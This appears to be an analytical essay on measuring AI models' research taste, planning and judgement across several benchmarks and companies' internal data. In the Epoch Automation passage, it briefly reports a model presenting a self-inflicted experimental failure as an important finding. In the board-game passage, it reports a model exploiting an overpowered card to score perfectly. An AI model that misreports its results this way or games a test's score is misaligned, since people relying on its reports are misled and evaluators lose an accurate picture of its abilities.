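The tasks are secret, except for one unused task that has been published. It supplies about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and the researcher must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text it has not seen. The researcher might first test a balanced selection without filtering, then remove menus and spam in the next experiment.

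The model under test only decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results. This keeps differences in programming skill out of the comparison. Each run may use 40 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI training. The human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, directed the same coding agent with the same budget. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

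Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model with an expert by measuring how long the better performer took to reach the other's final score. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 40 / 20 = 2. Very weak or very strong models are hard to compare with people directly, so they measure these models against GPT-4 or Opus 5 and then convert the result. A model's multiplier is an average over tasks and over six runs of each task.

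Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This means it reached the experts' results in less than half the processor time, and it did so at about a thirtieth of the cost. The interval is wide mainly because there are only 8 tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. At least two experts tried each task, and the comparison uses the best attempt, which sets a higher bar than a typical expert would.

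Opus 5, which did no better than chance on TASTE, has a multiplier of 1.29 on TasteVal, close to the experts' level. These results need not conflict, because in TASTE a model must judge a proposal without testing it, while in TasteVal it can try an idea, see the score and change its approach.

This freedom to try things is also the main reason for caution. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. TasteVal provides the problem, so it tests only the last two. Scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes, and the researcher sees a score on practice data after each one. The tasks are therefore checkable, although no program directly scores the decisions behind the result.

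The team tested how much the visible score matters by hiding it on four of the tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, although both models built their own tests in almost every run to try to make up for the missing score. Falls of roughly half would be expected if part of the skill depends on feedback, but with four tasks neither is statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, which gives no sign that progress is slower without a score. However, two models are too few to settle that question, which matters a great deal for forecasts of hard-to-check work.

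TasteVal provides little evidence about original ideas. A model labelled 540 of the final submissions and found none with an essential component that was missing from the existing literature. Most of the stronger runs combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no such inventions either, so the tasks may not reward them within 40 hours. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 mostly lacked this useful habit.

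### Two growth rates from the same runs

Jaffe and Sherburn also report a "performance multiplier", which is based only on a run's final score, regardless of how long the run took. A trivial solution counts as 0 and the experts' final score as 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
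| Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval from 8.4 to 29.8 months and no significant break in the trend. Both trends come from the same models doing the same experiments.

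They differ because progress within a run slows down. For a model weaker than the experts, the compute multiplier is the fraction of the 40 hours that the experts needed to match the model's final score, so the table roughly shows the experts' own progress. They reached 0.53 of their final score after about 5 hours, 0.70 after 11 and 0.84 after 19. The last 0.16 took the remaining 21 hours, so near the top, a slightly better result corresponds to many more hours of work.

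As models approached the experts' level, each gain in the final score therefore meant a larger gain in time. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier rose fourfold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, released about nine months apart, the final score rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier rose eightfold. So steady improvement in the final score can look like a sudden acceleration when measured in time. If the experts' progress stopped completely, a model that finished slightly above them would have an unlimited advantage in hours.

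This probably explains most of the difference, but there may also have been some real acceleration in the final scores. In the statistical test, the most likely break in the performance multiplier fell on the same date, the release of GPT-5.2, though eight tasks may be too few to confirm it. The break in the compute multiplier also appears when Jaffe and Sherburn plot the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of models' ability, instead of time. The multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on that index since GPT-5.2, compared with every 15.7 points before, so faster general progress alone does not explain the change.

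A third measurement from the project suggests slower progress. The team described 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks to several models, gave them the earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict each score. On the team's scale, predicting the same score as in the last experiment gives an error of 0.61, and chance variation keeps the error from falling below about 0.21. Models' average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, which has closed half the gap between those two figures. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap around October 2030. Predicting results is part of research judgement, because a researcher who can foresee an outcome does not need to run the experiment.

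A forecast depends heavily on which of these rates it uses. Another year at the recent pace would raise the compute multiplier from 2.3 to about 37 and the performance multiplier from 1.14 to about 2. The uncertainty in the faster rate alone would allow growth from 5-fold to more than 100-fold.

The compute multiplier suits forecasts of how fast an AI company will advance when processor time limits its research, and Jaffe and Sherburn use it this way in two existing forecasting models. The performance multiplier is better for estimating how much the result will improve after a fixed amount of work. Neither can be calculated yet for a hospital's reorganisation or an election campaign, because both multipliers require a score that shows when the model has matched the expert.

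## How far research judgement lags behind checkable work

A skill can lag because models are worse at it today, because they are improving at it more slowly, or both. Suppose models can do checkable tasks that take a person 16 hours, but can do tasks that depend on judgement only if they take a person one hour. If both lengths double every four months, models will reach any given length on the judgement tasks 16 months after they reach it on the checkable ones. If the length of the judgement tasks doubles only every eight months, the delay keeps growing. Models would then manage a month of checkable work (160 hours) after 13 months, but a month of judgement-heavy work only after 59 months, almost four years later. A forecaster needs to estimate separately how far behind models are now and how much more slowly they are improving.

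AI research provides the best data on both checkable work and research judgement, because AI companies keep records of their own work and organisations such as METR test models on AI research tasks. These tasks range from easily checked ones, such as making a program run faster, to matters of judgement, such as deciding which experiment is worth a month of computing.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

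On 20 November 2026 METR published new tests of public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

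In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation requires picking an ability worth measuring, inventing tasks that depend on it, and foreseeing how a model could score well without having that ability. No program can check whether a design achieves this. METR's researchers are well placed to judge because building evaluations is their job.

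A count of zero useful designs shows that models cannot yet do this work unaided, but it is a poor measure of how far behind they are. People's first ideas are often useless too. If METR's staff would call one in ten human designs useful, and models were as good as people, a set of 20 model designs would still contain no useful ones 12% of the time. With 50 designs, the chance would fall to 0.5%. The count also doesn't distinguish a design that needs an afternoon of repairs from a worthless one. Pass/fail scoring hid years of progress in the same way when 12 models tried to reproduce the debate experiment.

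In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But their scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which includes a similar task, have been rising, so models seem to be behind at rating arguments but improving.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, also quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. METR's earlier results gave some reason to expect this. In its original time-horizon study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when the scoring covered all of the work rather than only what a program could test.

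### What a better idea costs

The NanoGPT speedrun shows a lag in models' research skill even when results are timed. METR used it to compare the cost of progress by models and by people. The Decoder explains that METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and people would achieve the same improvement. The model achieves more for the money only below that budget.

METR estimated the cost of human labor by interviewing two of the project's most active contributors and by having Opus 4.6 judge the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

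The six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so even the best was worth using only on a small budget. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work buys a gain of about 4%, while Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% on a budget of up to that amount. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and an error of a factor of two or three could remove most of the difference.

The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. This agrees with what Greenblatt saw when he gave models an AI research problem that people had already optimised well. Newer models do better on TasteVal, but improvements are harder to find in the speedrun, because the models started from a record that volunteers had spent almost two years improving.

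### A factor of twenty

Greenblatt initially expected the time horizon on easily checked software work that needs few new ideas to be about 4 times the horizon on METR's tasks, but later raised his estimate to 20. In his spring essay for Redwood Research, he also called a factor well above 100 plausible. He thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap was not growing quickly.

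Together, these estimates imply that models could do easily checked software tasks 40 to 60 times as long as the ordinary tasks of an AI company. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 means a delay of about 17 months, and a factor of 40 to 60 means a delay of about two years. This conversion assumes both horizons grow at the same rate. Greenblatt thinks the horizon on easily checked work is growing faster than exponentially, because a model that reliably notices and fixes its mistakes can keep going almost indefinitely. In that case the ratio will increase, even if models improve at everything else as fast as before.

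The factor also depends on how often the model has to succeed. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on this easily checked work would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be closer to hours or days. An employer who needs nine projects out of ten to succeed would gain much less from easy checking.

Little current AI research is this easy to check. Greenblatt's examples of easily checked work include writing an optimised version of a precisely specified experiment, building well-specified internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most other research at AI companies needs expensive experiments, or taste and judgement to come up with the idea, set up the experiments and interpret the results. By taste and judgement he means making good calls "in cases that aren't totally straightforward".

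Poor judgement was the main obstacle when he tried to automate small AI safety projects. The models made somewhat bad choices, or thought something was good when it was not. He often compensated by having them carry out the project much more thoroughly, which added low-value work. With this approach, they completed fairly straightforward research that might take a person between a day and a few weeks. The same approach would be too expensive if each extra experiment were a large training run.

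Greenblatt also believes that models' taste is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. At the rate of improvement he saw in the spring, he thought models were at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as top human experts. This is an experienced user's impression, not a measurement. Measurements since then conflict. TASTE showed no visible trend over nine months, while models' compute multiplier on TasteVal doubled every three months.

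### OpenAI's record of its own research

Benchmarks and personal trials don't show how well agents do the tasks that researchers actually give them. OpenAI has published more about this than its competitors. Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

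OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The chance of success may vary between tasks even if the average is 46%. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, a researcher who has learned which ones to hand over will find agents more useful than the 46% average implies. OpenAI's researchers value their coding agents. When asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, they gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

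Success varies widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

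Agents did much better at communication than at building infrastructure, even though code is usually easier to check than a written message. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect if agents did best at checkable work. One possible reason is task length, since a message may take minutes and new infrastructure may take days. The standard of success may also differ, because a summary that reads well can pass as finished, while faulty code for running models tends to fail visibly. Such code also often has to work across many machines at once, and Greenblatt considers code of that kind much harder to build through small improvements.

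The 69% for communication is therefore weak evidence that agents have good judgement about what to communicate. According to TechRadar, agents at OpenAI still struggle with research judgement, planning experiments, software quality and producing reliable results. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

### Real tasks compared with benchmarks

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Using the companies' own data, he puts the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward correction for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

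For the benchmark side, Naam uses the rule of thumb that METR's 80% time horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He predicts a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times its real figure.

Much of this gap may come from METR's human completion times, which are probably too long for people who know the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that METR lists at two hours might then take a company's own researcher 12 minutes. A full tenfold speedup would shrink the gap to a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google, not far from Greenblatt's factor of two or three. The gap would be larger if experts are less than ten times faster.

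The benchmark horizons in this comparison are also predictions. The highest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. At the time, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. A straight extrapolation from the general index to nine hours could be wrong in either direction.

Even a gap of three or four would not measure judgement alone. On real tasks, an agent may also lack background that everyone in the team knows, or have to work with an undocumented system. Better access to a company's records could fix some of these problems without improving the agent's judgement.

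### Whether the gap is growing

There is some reason to suspect that AI models improve more slowly at hard-to-check work, which would matter more in the long run than any of these factors. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark whose setup developers had not focused on in RL. But it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change.

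However, METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed. That would mean models lag in some fields while improving at similar rates. But a time horizon can only cover tasks that somebody can mark as completed or failed, so these trends leave out the least checkable work.

Naam claims that the gap between benchmarks and real research is widening quickly. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough test of this claim. METR finds a model's horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its success at different task lengths:

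ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. If we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the left side for March is −1.21 for the shorter tasks and −1.90 for the longer ones, so b is 0.69. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the left side is zero, which is 1.21 / 0.69 ≈ 1.7 halvings below 2.8 hours, or about 51 minutes. The same method gives the October horizon and both 80% horizons. The last two rows of the table show the results if we assume a tenth of the tasks were impossible and count success only on the rest.

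| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, if a tenth were impossible | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4.4 months |
| 80% horizon, if a tenth were impossible | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |

For comparison, TechRadar reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb, this doubles the benchmark horizon every 4.3 months, or slightly more than triples it in seven months. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in the same seven months, or threefold if a tenth of the tasks were impossible. At 50% reliability, progress on real research has therefore almost kept pace with progress on benchmarks.

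The calculation supports Naam at 80% success. The horizon grew only 1.3-fold, or 1.7-fold with the correction, so the ratio of the benchmark horizon to it roughly doubled. Agents improved most on long tasks, where they had usually failed, and became only slightly more reliable on short ones. Reliability matters for judgement because a person who cannot easily check an agent's work needs it to be right nearly every time. On METR's own suite, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so the difference between them here may be specific to real work or to how OpenAI estimates success.

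The 80% rows are much less certain than the 50% rows, because they are extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam arrived at 16 minutes for OpenAI only after correcting upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The curve gives the same figure without any correction, so agents probably do worse on short tasks than it implies. Completion rates can also be compared without the curve. Agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could do at that modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months.

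Better models may not be the only cause of this growth. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, and some of that usage may have gone to longer runs or more attempts at each task. Researchers may also have changed what they delegate. If they gave agents harder tasks of the same length once the agents improved, the success rates understate the progress, and if they learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail, the rates overstate it.

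## What tests of planning, forecasting and professional work show

AI models' progress at AI research may be a poor guide to their progress at other work, because AI companies know that field best and gain the most from automating it. Other tests cover running a business, playing an unfamiliar game, doing office and freelance work, and predicting world events. The best models improved quickly on most of them between late 2025 and late 2026, but a higher score does not always mean better planning or judgement.

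### Planning in a simulated business and a board game

Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for several months. The model has to find suppliers, order stock by email before it runs out, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each step is easy, but staying consistent over hundreds of actions is hard, since a model that forgets an order may buy the same drinks twice. The score is what the business is worth at the end. In the first results, from 2025, the best model earned more on average than the one person who tried the test, but some of its runs failed. For example, a model might misread a delivery date and never get the business going again.

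The final balance reduces months of decisions to a single number, so two models can get the same result even if one planned better. For example, one model could end with $3,000 after ordering steadily and never running out of stock. Another could end with the same amount after having nothing to sell for a month and recovering only because a heatwave doubled the demand for drinks.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of planning that also measures learning from practice. It uses a board game about exploring a wilderness, which Epoch AI chose partly because models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game. A playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The score is the share of 21 objectives that the player reaches in the first five in-game days, and players have to discover the objectives themselves. Each model plays ten times and can keep notes.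 Only the better of the last two playthroughs counts, so the model can use the first eight to experiment.

The player plans on two levels. Before starting, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. During play, animals and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The cards therefore serve as the player's health, time and resources. Using cards to deal with a threat now may save more cards later, but leaves fewer for the objectives.

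Models were bad at planning in a board game in the summer of 2026. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), an expert reached 20 of the 21 objectives, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored far lower and did not improve over 30 playthroughs. The models tried few kinds of deck. They also lost 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, which left them fewer than eight rounds a day. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round and had about 15 rounds, and random play lost 3.5 and had about five. When Epoch AI gave the models all the advice one experienced player could think of, they reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they seem to have had trouble carrying out good plans as well as finding them. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

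Thirteen people completed a similar series of playthroughs in July and August, with almost the same information and interface as the models. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Epoch AI has found that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. They have also begun to learn from practice. In July, extra practice made no measurable difference to models' scores or lowered them. By October, in one version of the test, Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models reached two or three more. The human median is a rough standard because there were few players, and they came from the test creators' personal and professional networks.

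According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises this researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting an overpowered card that lets a player avoid most of the management of fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the card too, and finding such a shortcut is arguably good planning. But a perfect score achieved this way is not evidence that a model can pace itself through a long day, which is part of what Epoch AI wanted to measure. Epoch AI therefore banned the card, and its published score for Astra comes from the version without it.

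Progress has been similarly fast at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. Epoch AI found that they win up to 20% of runs at the hardest setting.

These gains are evidence that models can become much better at planning within months. But games have an automatic score and unlimited restarts, so developers could train models on them. Nobody has a comparable series of scores for plans that can be attempted only once, such as moving a hospital's wards.

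### Office tasks and freelance projects

GDPval, a test built by OpenAI, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a maker of medical equipment prepares a quote for a customer, using a price list and international standards. A professional and a model each produce the quote as a spreadsheet. An expert in the field compares the two without knowing which is which, and either picks the better one or calls it a tie. This method works for tasks that no program can score, and nobody has to write down in advance what makes a quote good.

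The best model won 47.6% of comparisons when OpenAI launched the test in 2025, according to Justified Posteriors, a podcast on the economics of AI. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. If the earlier figure also includes ties, the best score rose 26 points in a few months. Counting each tie as half a win would put GPT-5.2 Pro at 67%, clearly above the 50% expected if experts had no preference. Experts agree with one another only about 70% of the time, so a difference of a few points between models means little.

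Results on the Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, are very different. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). An agent gets the client's brief and input files, and has to deliver everything the freelancer delivered. For one project, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In February 2026, the best agent met this standard on 4% of projects.

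Brand and Burnham compare these tests with a third, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them, with revisions to make them harder for models | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | A written answer | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
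| Files supplied | Only relevant ones | Many irrelevant ones as well | Only relevant ones |
| Judge | Experts, by comparison with a professional's work | A model, using a rubric | People, by comparison with the freelancer's work |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The standard of judgement explains little of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since both measure whether the model's work is at least as good as a professional's. Length explains more, because the average Remote Labor Index project took 29 hours, about as long as four GDPval tasks. If a model had a 74% chance of doing each quarter of such a project well enough, it would complete the whole project 0.74⁴ ≈ 30% of the time. However, a few very long projects raise the average. Half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less, and the same calculation for 11.5 hours gives about 61%. The calculation is crude,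 because it treats the parts of a project as independent, but it suggests that length alone would not have brought the Remote Labor Index score anywhere near 4%.

Much of the rest probably comes from the kind of output. Models are generally weaker with images, video and sound than with text. The agents also lacked the right tools because they worked on Linux, which does not run Photoshop and some other professional design programs. In the first round of tests, they had only an hour per project and little suitable software. The low score therefore reflects trouble with tools and visual work as well as any lack of judgement. APEX-Agents gives another reason not to compare score levels between tests. Its tasks are much shorter than GDPval's, yet the best score was less than half as high, perhaps because the tasks included irrelevant files and were deliberately made hard.

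A trend within one test is more informative. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at launch to 4.17% for Opus 4.6 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the whole rise happened within about eight months. It gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1%, and notes that evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects. With 218 projects, the 95% margin of error on that score is about 5 points either way, so chance cannot explain the increase.

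The score rose more than sixfold, and another such rise would take it to about 100%. Odds are better for extending the trend because they have no upper limit. The odds of success rose from 0.026 to 0.188, a factor of 7.3. If they rose by the same factor over another eight months, they would reach 1.37, which is a success rate of 58%. This probably overestimates what better models alone will achieve, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better scaffolding. Installing the missing software removes an obstacle only once, and the remaining projects may be harder than those the agents have already completed.

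The comparison also depends on expensive human evaluators. The Decoder reports that when the team tried using models as judges, the models ranked the agents in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the success rate that people did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. Current agents are especially bad at using such software, so judge models have much the same weakness as the agents they assess.

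Neither test includes much of what makes professional work open-ended. In both, the model gets one set of instructions and delivers once, with no chance to ask what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that need direct contact with the client or long-term evaluation. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even models with near-perfect scores would change jobs without fully automating them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

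### Trying to automate Epoch AI

By early 2026 the best models had matched or beaten professionals on GDPval, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) suggests that people in many occupations should test models on their own regular tasks instead, and judge whether they would really use the output. Its author, Anson Ho, tried three of his in February. Each failed:

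- **Rebuilding an interactive website for a complex economic model.** Claude Code made a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Ho gave a 50% chance of success by late 2027.
- **Writing a newsletter article from supplied data.** After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total, Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. He gave a 50% chance of success by late 2028 or early 2029.
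- **Moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.** ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes. Ho gave a 50% chance of success by mid-2028.

Ho found writing the article easier than building the website, but expected models to take longer to learn to do it. He reasoned that companies would earn less from better writing than from better code, and would find improvements in writing harder to measure. He relied on intuition for the article because he saw no trend to extrapolate, whereas he could use METR's time horizons for the website. Moving the article is dull work, and the result is easy to check. It was difficult because it required operating websites by sight. METR's time horizons for that kind of work are 40 to 100 times shorter than its main ones, but have grown at about the same rate.

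Epoch AI later turned this trial into a larger series, the Epoch Automation Reports, with 11 tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Staff list what they would expect from a colleague's work and count how many of these requirements a model meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. None of the six models met the standard for an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models, and again all six fell short.

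Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The experiment otherwise looked complete, so the report would have misled a colleague who relied on it.

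Models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked to make one in the same style, but it crammed in too much information, whereas a human designer made a simple, clear chart. But a more basic chart task is no longer in the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The February trial used different tasks and no rubric, so the two sets of results cannot be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

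Results on AA-Briefcase, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, show a similarly wide gap between partial and complete success. Its projects would take several weeks, and the model has to find what it needs among thousands of messages, emails and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that become clear only by combining several sources. Someone checking the work quickly would probably miss those details too.

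Models can improve steadily even while few of their attempts succeed completely. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of models' work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found broad, continuous gains and little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If Epoch AI's tasks follow the same pattern, staff will keep redoing the models' work until the last few faults are gone.

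### Predicting world events

Forecasting an election or a war takes judgement, because the evidence is incomplete and the forecaster has to decide how much each piece matters. But the outcome eventually becomes public, unlike the value of a research direction. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on a forecasting website, compare people and AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

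The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on such questions. Most of these AI forecasters are specialised systems from start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, which add forecasting software to a model. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, and the blog expected them to catch up with top human forecasters by the end of the year. A year earlier, hardly anyone had thought AI could solve the problem so fully. The automated systems are also far cheaper and faster than a team of top human forecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

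Scoring a forecast is simple once the answer is known. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster gives p, the average score is:

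(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when p equals q, and the second part is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by giving an honest and accurate probability. Exaggerating or answering 50% to everything does not help in the long run.

One outcome is very little evidence of a forecaster's judgement. Suppose each event in a series has a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster always gives 50% while another always gives 60%. The second forecaster's average score is worse by only 0.01, but on any one question their scores differ by about 0.1 either way. Telling them apart with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes nearly 800 questions. Nobody can rerun an election to test a campaign plan, but there are enough different elections, court rulings and price changes to test a forecaster on that many questions.

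Developers can also avoid the wait by training models on questions that have already resolved. A developer can take a question from last year, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates by June, and give the model only news articles from before the question closed. The model makes several forecasts, each with its own reasoning. If the bank did cut rates, forecasts of 40%, 70% and 90% get Brier scores of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to reason as it did for the 90% forecast. That reasoning may have been overconfident, because the bank may have come close to deciding otherwise. Over thousands of questions, however, overconfidence worsens the average score, and the errors tend to cancel out.

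This method can leak the answer to the model. To prevent this, the event has to be more recent than the model's pretraining text, and none of the articles can contain later information. A developer who overlooks either condition could train a model to recall or look up events instead of predicting them. ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup avoid this problem because they collect forecasts before the events happen.

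### Questions without a complete answer

People who make decisions usually need to know what would happen under each of their options. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of how crime would change if a city cut its police budget instead of keeping it the same. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before the blog's report, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than the best human forecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person.

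Conditional questions also produce fewer scores. A forecast of what will happen if a party wins an election can't be scored if the party loses. When conditions have a one in five chance of coming true, about four in five such questions yield nothing to train on or test with. Even when the party wins, the result doesn't show what would have happened if it had lost.

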